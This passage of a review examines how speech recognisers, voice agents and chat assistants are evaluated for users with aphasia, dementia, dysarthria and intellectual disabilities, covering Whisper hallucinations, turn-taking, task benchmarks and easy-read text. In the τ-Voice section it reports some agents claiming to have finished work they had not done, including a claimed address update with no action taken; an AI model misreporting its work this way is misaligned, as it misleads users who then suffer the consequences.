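These studies can't be ranked against each other. Both the six-service audit and the test by Bao and colleagues used AphasiaBank, but Whisper had a WER of 14% on aphasic speech in the audit, while the largest Whisper model had 62.2% in the test. *Scaling ASR Improves Zero and Few Shot Learning* (2021) had already noted that published results couldn't be formally compared because studies divided the archive differently. A gap this wide probably also comes from how each team handled words that were hard to identify.

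### When nobody can confirm the intended word

Bao and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the speech of people with aphasia as short sentences in standard English, and trained their system on the results. They don't say whether they also rewrote the test references. If they did, a recogniser that accurately transcribed a broken sentence would have been penalised for every word GPT-4 had changed, which would help explain the 62.2%.

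The paper's main example presents "I want a coffee" as the correct interpretation of "Cuh... I... brown..water". That may well be right, since "cuh" could be the start of "coffee", and coffee is a brown liquid. But the speaker might also have wanted a cola or a cup, or been complaining about brown tap water, and only the speaker could confirm which. A system trained on such references learns to guess, and a test that uses them gives it a higher score for making the same guesses as GPT-4.

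Leaving uncertain words out of transcripts creates a different problem. In *WhisperD*, Akinrintoyo, Abdelhalim and Salomons (2025) trained Whisper on the speech of people with dementia, and deleted the marks that transcribers had left where they couldn't make out a word. The trained system then tried to fill some of those gaps from context. The researchers see this guessing as useful, and some guesses may have been right, but the score counted them all as errors, the same as hallucinations.

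The problem is easier when the evaluator knows what the person was trying to say. *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* (Davudova, Gruia and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper on recordings of 87 stroke patients and 132 healthy people of similar age naming 30 drawings. The off-the-shelf medium-sized model had a WER of 97.6% for the patients and 90.9% for the healthy speakers, so the main difficulty was transcribing single words rather than the effects of the strokes. Further training on both groups cut the patients' WER to 26.4%. Training on healthy speakers alone cut it to 27.7%, which is encouraging because their recordings are much easier to collect.

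In a naming test, the recogniser must also preserve mistakes. One patient said "comg" for "comb", and a trained system wrote "comb", which erased the error a therapist would want to count. Whisper tends to output likely words, and "comg" is not a word. In the test recordings, patients failed to say the target word 88 times, and the best system wrote it anyway only twice. But many of those 88 answers may have sounded nothing like the target, so the risk for near misses such as "comg" could be well above two in 88.

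It seems best to keep uncertain words in the test, mark them, and score them separately. WER can then cover the words that transcribers agree on. A second measure can count how often the system writes a word where the transcribers could not make one out. When a picture makes clear which word the person meant, a third can record whether the output contains the word they said, the word they meant, or neither.

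### Hallucination and silence

Whisper writes its transcript one piece at a time, basing each piece on the audio and the text it has already written. During a silence, the audio contains no words to transcribe, and Whisper may produce text from patterns it learned in training. It often inserts a stock phrase, such as an acknowledgement or a line that sounds like a subtitle, but it can also insert a plausible continuation of what the person was saying. Long pauses create more opportunities for these errors. In the recordings used by Mei and colleagues, people with aphasia were silent for 30% of the time on average, compared with 18% for the other speakers.

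*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper on AphasiaBank. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researchers ran 13,140 segments through Whisper several times and checked by hand the ones where the transcripts differed. About 1% of segments contained an invented phrase or sentence, though the true rate may have been higher, since this method would have missed any invention that was identical in every run. Inventions were more common for people with aphasia than for the comparison group. In one case, a speaker described falling ill with a virus, and Whisper added that the person "took Hyperactivated Antibiotics". The researchers judged 38% of the inventions harmful, for example because they introduced violence or a false claim of authority.

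Mei and colleagues later found 56 hallucinations in Whisper's transcripts, 53 of them for people with aphasia. That is 1.2% of the segments from people with aphasia and 0.2% of the rest. These are minimum figures because the researchers checked only 1,198 suspicious files by hand. A segment is usually one turn in an interview, so at 1.2%, a conversation with twenty turns from a person with aphasia would have about a one in five chance of containing at least one hallucination, if the turns were independent. Such errors matter in medicine, where a note-taking tool built on Whisper had transcribed over seven million doctor visits, according to reporting that Mei and colleagues cite.

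Silence is clearly part of the cause. When the researchers made small edits to some recordings, such as adding a few seconds of silence at the end, Whisper produced 85 hallucinations for people with aphasia and 65 for the comparison group. So silence can trigger hallucinations after fluent speech too. It may not be the whole explanation, because in the unedited recordings aphasia still raised the odds of a hallucination after accounting for pauses and background noise. The size of that extra risk is very uncertain, since the comparison group had only three cases of hallucination.

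The audit found no hallucinations from the other five services, but some newer recognisers besides Whisper also hallucinate. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested newer systems on recordings of noise, where the correct output is no text. Qwen3-ASR, which had the lowest WER on dysarthric speech in the study by Moure and colleagues, produced text for 25.2% of the files, and two other recent recognisers did so for 25.2% and 29.3%. Smaller recognisers can also inherit the problem, because developers train some of them on Whisper's transcripts, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out.

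Hallucination rates on audio without speech vary widely from test to test. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites 40.3% for Whisper large-v3, while Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9% for the same model on their own clips. The rate depends on the type and length of the sound. These figures are not estimates for aphasic conversation, where silences fall between stretches of speech and the measured rate is closer to 1% of turns.

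Several fixes look promising. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal signals while it was running and cut the hallucination rate from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of over 80% with no loss of accuracy. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) takes a simpler approach, collecting the phrases Whisper invents most often and deleting them from transcripts, but this could also delete phrases the speaker really said. All these figures come from audio without speech, so the methods still need testing on people who pause for five seconds and then carry on.

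A test for words that a system adds during pauses has to leave the pauses in. Akinrintoyo and colleagues removed long silences when they prepared their recordings, which is reasonable for training a recogniser but would hide these added words in an evaluation. An evaluator can keep the full recordings, mark the pauses and count any words the system places in them. Pauses may also make a voice agent interrupt the speaker.

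### Dementia and scripted commands

People with dementia may struggle to find words, and their voices can also change. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied how the voice affects transcription. The study used two fairly small versions of Whisper to transcribe recordings of 83 older adults reading commands to Amazon's Alexa, such as "Alexa, turn the bedroom light red". Thirty had normal cognition, 28 had mild cognitive impairment (a decline that is noticeable but less severe than dementia) and 25 had dementia.

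WER averaged about 32% for people with dementia, compared with 12% for those with normal cognition and 14% for those with mild impairment. The difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance. The gap for dementia remained after adjustment for age, sex, race, education and experience with voice assistants. Quieter speech and a less steady voice were associated with more errors, and both were more common in the dementia group.

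The gap depended a lot on the command and on the recogniser. Cohn and colleagues' statistical model implies that WER for people with dementia was about 25 points higher than for the normal group on commands that control devices, but only about 5 points higher on reminders. Many of the device commands are very short ("Alexa, pause"), which may partly explain this. Compared with the smaller Whisper model, the larger one cut WER by about 22 points for people with dementia and only 6 for the normal group. Cohn and colleagues chose small models because they can run on a laptop, which keeps health recordings private. A bigger model might narrow the gap further, so the 32% shouldn't be used to estimate how current commercial assistants would perform.

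Like the Google Home study by Masina and colleagues, this one supplied the wording, so it couldn't show how people manage with their own. Someone at home has to remember that the assistant can change the lights, think of the word "bedroom" and finish the sentence before losing track of it. The researchers left out off-task speech and anything that didn't match the script, so saying the wrong word didn't affect the score. They also excluded four people with severe cognitive impairment, some of whom had completed only two or three commands. Two participants with dementia had trouble saying the wake word "Alexa", without which the device doesn't respond.

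The result for mild cognitive impairment is weak evidence that these users have no extra difficulty, because reading aloud removes the word-finding problems that might set them apart. The researchers also assigned people to this group using a short screening test, not a clinical diagnosis. An earlier study of read commands, which Cohn and colleagues cite, found a WER of 27% for people with mild impairment and 22% for people without it.

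Speech recognition also has problems with less scripted speech from people with dementia. Akinrintoyo and colleagues worked mostly with recordings of people describing a picture and doing other language tasks. The off-the-shelf medium Whisper model had a WER of 39% on speakers who were not in the training data, and further training cut this to 24%. It also raised the share of "uh"s and "um"s that Whisper kept from 4% to 70%, which matters if a clinician wants to track hesitation over time. Before the further training, Whisper sometimes wrote nothing for people who spoke quietly, and it transcribed "uh distinct" as "staked".

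A 2026 preprint on speech as a health measure, also titled *Beyond Word Error Rate* like the dictation study described earlier, tested eight recognisers on people with dementia and healthy older adults. All the measures were worse for people with dementia. The transcripts also distorted the mix of nouns, verbs and other word types in ways that WER didn't capture, much like the missing verbs in the aphasia transcripts.

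A better test of home commands would give people a goal instead of a sentence to say. The evaluator could say that the bedroom is too dark, let the person ask for help in their own words, and include every attempt in the score, even those without the wake word.

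## Voice agents: interruption, recovery and task completion

A voice agent has to decide in real time whether a silence is a pause or the end of the person's turn. If it mistakes a pause for the end, it will act on only part of the request, even if the recogniser correctly transcribed every word it received.

### Deciding when the user has finished

The simplest endpointing method is a silence timer. A voice activity detector classifies each moment of sound as speech or not, and the timer starts whenever speech stops. If the timer runs out before the person speaks again, the agent replies.

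Silence is a poor signal that someone has finished their turn, even with fluent speakers. Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) had annotators label 30 hours of studio conversation between 53 pairs of voice actors for *TURNBENCH*. The median gap when one person took over from the other without overlapping was 0.38 seconds, while the median pause within one person's turn was 0.51 seconds. A silence timer short enough to feel natural will therefore run out in the middle of many turns.

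People with aphasia pause far more than healthy speakers. *AphaVoice* (2026), which describes a synthetic voice that imitates aphasic speech, cites measurements in which silence filled 50% to 61% of spontaneous speech, depending on the type of aphasia, against 21% for healthy speakers. People with aphasia spoke 61 to 88 words a minute, compared with about 140 for healthy speakers. The gap was smaller in the AphasiaBank recordings that Mei and colleagues used, so the amount of pausing depends on who is speaking and what they are doing.

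A modest risk at each pause adds up over a whole request. Suppose a user pauses four times, and each pause has a 20% chance of outlasting the timer. The chance that all four pauses are short enough is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the agent cuts the user off in 59% of such requests. At 2% per pause, it does so in 8%. These figures assume that the pauses are independent, but a tired speaker's long pauses probably cluster, which would leave some requests with few interruptions and make others nearly impossible to complete.

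The alternative to a timer is a model trained on recorded conversations to predict when a turn is ending. It can use the pitch and rhythm of the voice, the words so far, or both. Jiang and colleagues tested 14 systems, from simple rules to learned models. The strongest, which predicts who will be speaking over the next few moments, detected 84.5% of turn endings with a median delay of 368 milliseconds. In smooth handovers, human listeners started to speak a median of 151 milliseconds before the other person had finished, and no system could match that without too many false alarms.

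*Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026), a survey of 136 works, cites an experiment in which a system ended speakers' turns too early more often when it was given their words as well as the sound.

Prosody and grammar could both mislead a model that judges when an atypical speaker has finished. Someone with dysarthria may speak in a flat voice that fades in the middle of a sentence, which can sound like an ending. Someone with Broca's aphasia may finish a request ("tablets, eight") without producing a complete sentence, so a model that relies on grammar might keep waiting. Someone who says "turn on the light" and then searches for the word "bedroom" sounds finished but isn't. An evaluator can predict a timer's mistakes from a few recordings, because they depend directly on the length of the person's pauses. A learned model's mistakes depend on its training data, and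 an evaluator can find them only by testing the model on the people concerned.

### What a longer wait costs

The obvious remedy is a longer timer, and a rough calculation shows how much longer it would need to be. If pause lengths follow an exponential distribution, the chance that a pause continues falls by the same proportion with every extra second. Cutting the risk of interruption at each pause from 20% to 2% would then require a timer ln(0.02) ÷ ln(0.20), or about 2.4, times as long, so a one-second timer would become a 2.4-second one. People searching for a word probably have more very long pauses than this distribution predicts, so the true figure may be higher.

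Every user would wait the extra 1.4 seconds on every turn, or almost half a minute over a 20-turn call. Agents already exceed the half-second delay above which conversation tends to feel slow. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a DeepLearning.AI news report, states that GPT-Realtime-2 takes 1.12 seconds to produce audio at its lowest reasoning effort and 2.33 seconds at high effort. The longer timer would more than double the shorter delay.

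A personal device can avoid the trade-off between cut-offs and delay by storing a longer timer for one user. Developers of a public telephone line can't know who will call, but the system could lengthen the timer for the rest of a call if the caller keeps talking when a reply starts. In either case, an evaluator should report cut-offs and delay together, because any agent can reduce its cut-offs by waiting longer.

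### Speaking too early and acting too early

A voice agent can do real damage by acting on half a request, even if it stays silent, whereas interrupting the speaker may do little harm if the agent keeps listening. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures both errors using recordings of 12 people making 100 requests, such as booking a flight or changing a payment account, with natural hesitations and changes of mind. A request counted as completed only if the agent called exactly the right functions with the right details.

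| Agent | Requests completed | Completed when the speaker paused | Spoke before the user finished | Acted before the user finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 56% | 13.5% | 10.8% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 50% | 19.2% | 16.9% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 44% | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| Chain of Whisper, GPT-4o and a synthetic voice | 45% | 44% | 33.0% | – |
| Grok | 43% | 33% | 25.5% | 41.6% |
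| Ultravox | 41% | 33% | 47.9% | 23.2% |

Ultravox talked over users most often, usually with filler such as "Let me check on that". Grok did so less often but called functions early far more often. An evaluator who counted only spoken interruptions would rank Grok well ahead of Ultravox and miss the early function calls.

Every agent completed fewer requests when the speaker paused. But judging by the scores, only about 18 recordings tested this, so no agent lost more than two requests. The evidence on self-correction is a little stronger. When people changed a detail partway through ("to New York, actually, make that Boston"), the best agent completed 59% of requests and the chain only 18%. People with aphasia often correct themselves while searching for a word, so failures on self-corrections may affect them more than failures on pauses.

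*A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) describes an agent designed to separate talking from calling functions. It often responds to a pause with a short phrase like "Okay, I am here", keeps listening, and usually has the whole request before it calls a function. It therefore has a high interruption rate on the same recordings without the usual loss of information.

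A voice agent whose interruptions seem harmless may still work badly for someone with aphasia or dementia. *Everything Counts* (2025), a study of how people talk with voice agents, describes earlier research in which users became frustrated when an assistant started speaking before they had finished. Even a friendly remark could make a person lose a word they were struggling to find. Evaluators therefore need to count these interruptions too, and record whether the speaker finished the request afterwards.

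### Getting back on track

Users also need to interrupt the agent, for instance to say "no, eight in the evening" while it is saving a reminder for the morning. To recover, the agent has to do more than stop talking. Negi and colleagues point out that stopping an agent's speech doesn't necessarily stop an action it has already begun, so a user could hear it go quiet and wrongly assume that it had cancelled the mistake.

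Few tests check the state of a task after a voice agent is interrupted. Negi and colleagues examined three published reports on voice agents in detail, and none measured this. In one of the three, users couldn't interrupt at all while the agent was carrying out an action. A better test would interrupt the agent at a fixed point, let the conversation finish, and then compare the saved result, such as a reminder, with what the user wanted.

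Interruption handling matters more for people with weak or slow speech, who may speak too quietly for the agent to detect an interruption, or too slowly to correct it before it finishes. An evaluator could measure how long each user takes to say "stop" and be understood, and compare that with how long the agent takes to complete an action.

### Disfluent questions in VocalBench-DF

An agent that receives the whole request still has to make sense of the hesitations and repetitions in it. *VOCALBENCH-DF* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 speech models on 2,300 general-knowledge questions, first spoken fluently and then altered in nine ways. The score for each alteration is the model's accuracy as a share of its accuracy on the fluent version. The table gives the average score across the models.

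| Change to the spoken question | Share of fluent accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Background music | 97% |
| Silent pauses | 90% |
| Irrelevant talk after the question | 90% |
| Filler words such as "um" | 89% |
| White noise | 88% |
| Other people talking | 88% |
| Repeated sounds or words | 76% |
| A wrong question, then a correction | 74% |
| Irrelevant talk, then "let's start over" and the question | 48% |

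Each model kept either less than 30% or more than 85% of its accuracy after a restart, so the 48% average mainly reflects how many models of each kind the study included.

The results on repetition are the most relevant to people who stutter. Models kept 95% of their accuracy when whole words were repeated, 72% when the first sound of a word was repeated ("ca-ca-capital"), and 65% when the repeated sound could be anywhere in the word. A chain of Whisper and GPT-4o kept 95% on average over all nine changes, compared with 82% for the speech models, mostly because it handled corrections and restarts almost perfectly.

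These drops don't show how the models would perform for disabled people, because all the speech was synthetic. The researchers used a speech generator to read out the altered text and inserted silences between words. Annotators checked a sample and found it almost always understandable. Even at the hardest setting, no pause lasted more than 0.9 seconds, whereas someone with aphasia may pause for several seconds. Liu and colleagues cite Parkinson's disease and stroke as reasons for the work, but acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't cover articulation disorders. The benchmark also scores only the answer, so it can't detect whether an agent would have interrupted during a pause.

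Short silences still reduced accuracy in some systems. At the hardest pause setting, a system that combined a language model with an older speech recogniser, Wav2Vec, kept only 66% of its accuracy, while the same language model with Whisper kept 88%. A pause can therefore cause transcription errors as well as end the turn.

### Whole tasks in τ-Voice

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks in shopping, air travel and telecoms. A language model with a synthetic voice played the caller, and the score depended mainly on the company's database at the end of the call. If the customer wanted an exchange and the records didn't show the right one, the agent failed, even if the conversation had been pleasant.

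The voice agents completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clean audio and American accents. With background noise, varied accents, interruptions and a poor telephone line, they completed 26% to 38%. A reasoning model handling the same tasks in text completed 85%.

These scores are already out of date. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in its post *𝜏-voice* that the best score reached 67% in April 2026, with a newer xAI model that reasons before it acts. This score appears to be for realistic audio, since it is 29 points above the earlier best of 38%. The remaining findings come from the older agents, but they still help show where calls fail.

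Many calls failed at the identity check because the agents got names and email addresses wrong, even when the caller spelled them out. Callers with dysarthria would probably find this stage even harder, since letters such as B, D and P differ only in a brief consonant. Some agents also claimed to have finished work they hadn't done. One told the caller it had updated a shipping address when it had taken no action.

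The effect of an unfamiliar voice varied greatly between companies. When the researchers changed only the accents, xAI's success rate on shopping tasks fell from 48% to 30%, while Google's barely changed (45% to 44%). The accents were synthetic too, so Ray and colleagues treat these figures as indicative, but they fit the pattern seen in speech recognisers, where systems with similar scores on typical speech can differ greatly on unusual voices.

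The agents differed just as much in how they handled turns. In realistic audio, OpenAI's agent spoke before the caller had finished in 14% of turns, Google's in 21% and xAI's in 84%. But OpenAI's correctly ignored only 6% of coughs, "mm-hmms" and asides to somebody else in the room, compared with 54% for Google's and 57% for xAI's. An agent that reacts to every sound would be a poor fit for someone whose condition causes involuntary noises, or whose carer sits beside them and prompts them.

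τ-Voice names speech impediments as a concern but doesn't simulate any. Its callers are also more patient than real people and never forget what they wanted. A caller with dementia might lose the thread after the third request to spell a surname, and no result from these simulated callers can show how often that would happen.

### Whose speech the tests contain

Negi and colleagues found 21 benchmarks published up to 2 October 2026 that score what a voice agent gets done, such as a correct function call or a completed booking. Only five use recordings of real people. Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 is one, and the others cover identity checks, driving directions, requests to smart glasses, and commands that may not be meant for the agent.

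The survey doesn't show whether any of the five tests includes disabled speakers. It has categories for real speech, languages other than English and varied accents, but none for disability. Lin and colleagues describe the 12 speakers in their benchmark by accent and language background and don't mention disability. Readers couldn't tell from the results whether any of them had a speech impairment.

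Developers' own testing could have the same gap. OpenAI's *voice agent evaluation*, a guide for developers, recommends starting with synthetic audio and a single request, then using saved recordings. This order is sensible for finding bugs, but the tests will include disabled people's speech only if someone has already collected it. Saved recordings also can't show how a person reacts to a mistake.

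*Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (DeVries, Okosi and colleagues, 2026) did test a working assistant with people who have atypical speech. Twenty deaf or hard-of-hearing people who use their voices gave an Amazon Echo Show ten set commands in each of three ways. They spoke to it directly, spoke to a hidden researcher who repeated the command clearly, or chose from suggestions on a touchscreen. When speaking directly, they could repeat a command as often as they liked or give up.

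Usability ratings did not differ significantly between the methods, though with 20 people the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Surprisingly, a trained human interpreter didn't produce clearly better ratings than Alexa alone. Ratings may not be sensitive enough for this comparison, since people differ in how much trouble they expect from a voice assistant. Counting the attempts each command took would measure the difference in effort more directly.

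### Nine months with Alexa

*Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026) followed one Italian-speaking woman with Down syndrome who used an Amazon Echo at home for nine months, mainly to play music. She had roughly 600 to 850 logged interactions in most months. That is far more than in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), where 15 smart speakers, each placed with older adults for four weeks, recorded a total of 2,552 exchanges, or about 170 per device.

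Two-word phrases succeeded 50.7% of the time. Full sentences did better in one respect, as 59.4% of them got the user exactly what she asked for without a simpler version of the command. But across commands of two to eleven words, length had almost no relationship with success (correlation 0.064), so advice to keep commands short would not have helped her much.

One user's commands sometimes failed for reasons other than pronunciation. The words "notification" and "stop" were not part of her everyday vocabulary. She could end a song with an Italian equivalent such as "basta", but the notification feature required the word "notification", and those commands often failed. A scripted test would have missed this. She also played music loudly, and the device sometimes couldn't pick up her command to stop it.

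The share of commands the user repeated after a failure fell from about 20% in the early months to under 10% at the end. Senette attributes this to the user adapting, and there is some direct evidence for that. The user worried at first about the wake word, which she pronounced "Alessa", but became more confident once she found that it worked anyway.

But at least three other things could have lowered the figure. Amazon can update Alexa at any time, and the study could not hold the software constant. She may have stopped asking for things that never worked, or given up sooner after a failure, which also reduces repeats. General discouragement is unlikely, because she used the device as much as ever and the average outcome of her commands improved over the same period. But that average covers only the commands she still tried.

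Replaying old recordings could distinguish between these explanations. If an evaluator plays her first month's commands to the current system and more of them succeed than when she first gave them, the system has improved. If the success rate on the old recordings is unchanged but her newer commands succeed more often, she has adapted. Senette plans to release the anonymised audio, which would make part of this test possible.

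If she did most of the adapting, the falling curve is weak evidence that the system improved, and she might have to start again with a different assistant. A company could still report that curve as proof that its product "learns".

The study also tracked what the user did after the conversation, which most tests don't measure. She carried out 1,280 (95%) of Alexa's 1,350 spoken prompts that called for action, including all 270 reminders to take medication. Her caregiver's reminders had previously worked about half the time, though that figure is only an estimate. One enthusiastic user can't show how well reminders work for others, but whether they lead to action matters to someone who asks to be reminded about tablets.

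### Measuring the work left to the user

Task completion alone doesn't show whether a request worked first time or took four attempts and a carer's help. Four measures can show this, and all of them count goals (the things a person set out to do) rather than commands, because one goal may take many commands.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Retries to success | Attempts after the first, for each goal the user achieved |
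| Correction burden | Time spent repeating, rephrasing and correcting, as a share of all the time the user spent communicating with the agent |
| Abandonment | Share of goals the user stopped pursuing without achieving them |
| Severity of wrong actions | Number of wrong actions at each level of harm, and whether the user noticed |

The average number of retries per success is misleading unless evaluators also report how often users give up. Suppose a user has ten goals in a week. Six succeed at once, two succeed after two retries each, and the user abandons two. The average is 0.5 retries per success. A month later, six succeed at once and the user abandons the other four after one failure each. The average has fallen to zero, but the user now achieves six goals instead of eight.

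Evaluators can't identify abandonment from logs alone. A person who falls silent after an error may have given up, asked a relative or decided that the result was good enough. Evaluators have to ask or observe, and should count separately any goals that a carer completed. Asking what the person would like to do with the device, both at the start and later, also helps because people stop attempting tasks they expect to fail.

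Correction burden is better measured in time than in turns. At 61 to 88 words a minute, the rates in *AphaVoice*, saying "remind me to take my tablets at eight" takes between 5.5 and 8 seconds. At 140 words a minute it takes about 3.4. Each repetition takes the slower speaker roughly twice as long, and someone composing by eye gaze far longer, but the number of turns would be the same for all three.

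A simple severity scale might have three levels: errors the user can see and undo at once, such as turning on the wrong lamp; errors that lose the user money or time; and errors that could cause injury, such as a reminder that leads to a double dose. The evaluator should report the count at each level, because an average could hide one double dose among a hundred wrong lamps. False reports of success belong on the scale too, since the caller whose address the agent never changed would find out only when the parcel went astray.

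*Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (2026) tested whether agents act on speech not meant for them, such as a remark to someone else or a person talking to themselves. Agents could often identify the function the words implied, but failed to use the context to decide whether to act at all. People who live with carers, or who talk through a task aloud to keep track of it, would run into this problem more often than most people.

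Asking for confirmation before acting reduces severe errors but adds to the correction burden, because each request takes an extra turn. It makes sense to ask only before actions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo, though confirmation protects only users who understand the question.

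## Chat assistants and users with intellectual disabilities

Text chat doesn't use a speech recogniser or a silence timer, so the remaining failures are in the messages the user and the model exchange.

For a user with an intellectual disability, an evaluator needs to check three things separately:

- Message understanding: whether the model works out what the user wants from a message that may be short, misspelt or ambiguous.
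- Comprehension: whether the user understands the answer and remembers it for long enough to use it.
- Respect: whether the answer treats the user as a capable adult.

A system can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, it might correctly interpret "wen tablit" as a question about medicine but answer in six paragraphs, which may be too long for the user to follow. Or it might give a 40-year-old man a short, clear answer but treat him like a child by telling him to ask his mother.

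### Audits of answers about disability

Many audits of language models measure how the models write about disabled people, rather than how they respond to disabled users. For *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 35 questions about policy and design, such as how workplaces could become more accessible. GPT-4.1 then recorded which of nine disability categories each answer covered. The researchers deliberately left out first-person questions, such as a user asking how to manage their own vision impairment.

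The models covered 44–64% of the categories on average. Depending on the model, 74–94% of answers mentioned vision impairments, but only 11–34% mentioned speech impairments and 14–43% mentioned genetic and developmental conditions such as Down syndrome. None of the 595 answers covered this last group in detail. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, graded the answers and ranked first, although a second model acting as judge mostly agreed with its coverage decisions.

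These results matter to a council officer who asks a chat assistant how to design a new library, but they don't show whether a man with Down syndrome could use the same assistant to find out when the library opens. The coverage score could even give higher marks to answers that are worse for him. A 300-word answer that names all nine categories gets full marks, while a four-line answer that he can read and that covers only what he asked gets one ninth of the marks.

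### Short, misspelt and ambiguous messages

*Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, a 2019 research roadmap, warned that conversational agents might misread atypical spelling or phrasing and recommended testing them with people of varied cognitive abilities. Today's language models usually understand misspelt words, but ambiguity is harder for them because a short message may not contain enough information to determine what the user wants.

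Suppose a user types "tablet stuck". The user may have a frozen computer or a pill lodged in their throat, and a wrong guess could be dangerous. The best reply is probably one short question with two picture buttons, for "computer" and "medicine". Buttons are safer than asking "Do you mean a computer?", because the user might answer "yes" whatever they meant.

An evaluator needs to know the goal behind such a message to score the reply, so they should ask the user at the time or set the goal beforehand. Each reply then counts as meeting the goal, asking a useful question or guessing wrongly. Real messages are better test material than standard sentences with letters swapped at random, because people often misspell words by sound and, as in Senette's Alexa study, their vocabulary may differ from the system's.

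Users with intellectual disabilities may have more trouble writing messages to a chat assistant than understanding its replies. In *Towards Accessible Information Retrieval for Children With a Mild Intellectual Disability* (Weijers, Ooms and colleagues, 2026), children explored topics with either a chat system built on GPT-4o or Google search. They understood GPT-4o's language well but struggled to formulate what to type. They also stayed more engaged when the system felt personal and continued from earlier conversations. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, but a newer model with the same empty text box would leave users with the same difficulty in starting.

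A test that starts from collected messages leaves out goals that users couldn't put into a message. If a user has ten goals, can type a message for six and gets a suitable answer to five, the model succeeds on 83% of messages but the user achieves only 50% of their goals. Evaluators should report both figures.

### Easy-read text

Easy-read text uses short sentences with one idea each, everyday words and pictures that support the meaning. *A Multilingual Human Annotated Corpus of Original and Easy-to-Read Texts* (2026) adds short lines, large type and explanations of difficult terms to these features.

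Easy-read text is simpler than plain language, which is for the general public. Kumar, Glazko and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Readability Metrics* that US federal plain-language guidance aims for a sixth- to eighth-grade reading level, roughly ages 11 to 14. The Minimized Text Complexity guidelines, which researchers wrote for readers with intellectual disabilities, aim for third grade (about age 8) or below, with at least 92% common words.

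*Using AI for Accessible Medical Reports for Patients with Intellectual Disabilities* (Satterfield, Benson-Goldberg and colleagues) cites research in which about a third of people with intellectual disabilities read below a third-grade level and another third could not read effectively at all. Many users therefore need the system to read its answers aloud, and an evaluation limited to people who can read leaves them out.

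According to *A Human-in/on-the-Loop Framework for Accessible Text Generation* (2026), NHS England requires health services to offer accessible formats such as easy read, and Spain's national standard emphasises having people with intellectual disabilities check the texts. *Easy Read Health Information for people with Intellectual Disabilities* (Wilson, 2026) reviewed 29 studies and found that people valued easy-read material, but that evidence of its effectiveness was limited and mostly low quality.

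Some individual easy-read rules may not help either. Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, cite a test of 28 people in which negation and personal pronouns, supposedly too difficult for these readers, caused hardly any problems. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which adding connecting words or using more common words did not reliably help readers with intellectual disabilities to draw inferences. Even when a model follows every easy-read rule, evaluators therefore still need to test whether people understand its text.

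### Why readability formulas are weak proxies

Developers often check simplified text with a formula instead of readers. The most common is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which *The Biased Oracle* (2025), a study of medical explanations by language models, gives as:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The result is a US school grade, so a lower number means easier text. It depends only on the average length of sentences and words. Shuffling the words within each sentence doesn't change it, and neither does replacing a true statement with a false one of the same length. The word "ibuprofen" raises the grade even if the reader takes it every week, while "stools" lowers it even though some readers will think of seats.

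Kumar and colleagues applied 28 automated measures, including this one, to 33 documents that disability organisations had simplified. The average grade fell from 14.7 to 10.2, and only 10 of the 33 reached eighth grade or below. The organisations' staff nevertheless described their documents as successful and said that readers gave good feedback. Some difficult legal terms had to stay for accuracy. The formula's grades conflict with the assessments of experienced practitioners, but the study did not test readers' understanding, so it doesn't show which is the better guide to comprehension. The documents may have been too hard.

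### One medicine instruction, simplified badly and well

The table shows an invented instruction for a prescribed painkiller with two simplifications and their Flesch-Kincaid grades.

| Version | Text | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Take one tablet twice daily with food. Do not take ibuprofen during treatment. Discontinue use and seek urgent medical advice if your stools turn black. | 6.1 |
| Bad simplification | Take your tablets two times a day. Eat good food. Tell your carer if you feel ill. | −0.2 |
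| Good simplification | This medicine is for your joint pain. Take 1 tablet with breakfast. Take 1 tablet with your evening meal. Do not take ibuprofen. Ibuprofen is another medicine for pain. Black poo can mean you are bleeding inside. If your poo is black, stop the tablets. Then get medical help straight away. | 3.8 |

The original contains seven facts the patient needs: one tablet, twice a day, with food, no ibuprofen, watch for black stools, stop if they appear, and get urgent help. The bad version keeps only "twice a day". It changes "with food" to general advice about eating, and black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, to "feel ill". It also assumes that the patient has a carer.

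The good version keeps all seven facts and adds what the medicine is for. In *An Australian Co‐Designed Template for Accessible Medicines Information* (2026), 31 people in six focus groups asked for that information, along with the dose, the side effects and where to get help. In a finished leaflet, each line would have a picture, such as a tablet beside a breakfast plate. A pharmacist should still check it, because "with breakfast" is an interpretation of "twice daily" and won't suit someone who skips breakfast.

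The bad version gets by far the best score on the formula. The good version misses a third-grade target, and the quickest way to make it pass is to delete the sentence explaining ibuprofen, which lowers its grade to 2.7. A developer optimising for the formula would therefore remove the kind of explanation that easy-read text is meant to add.

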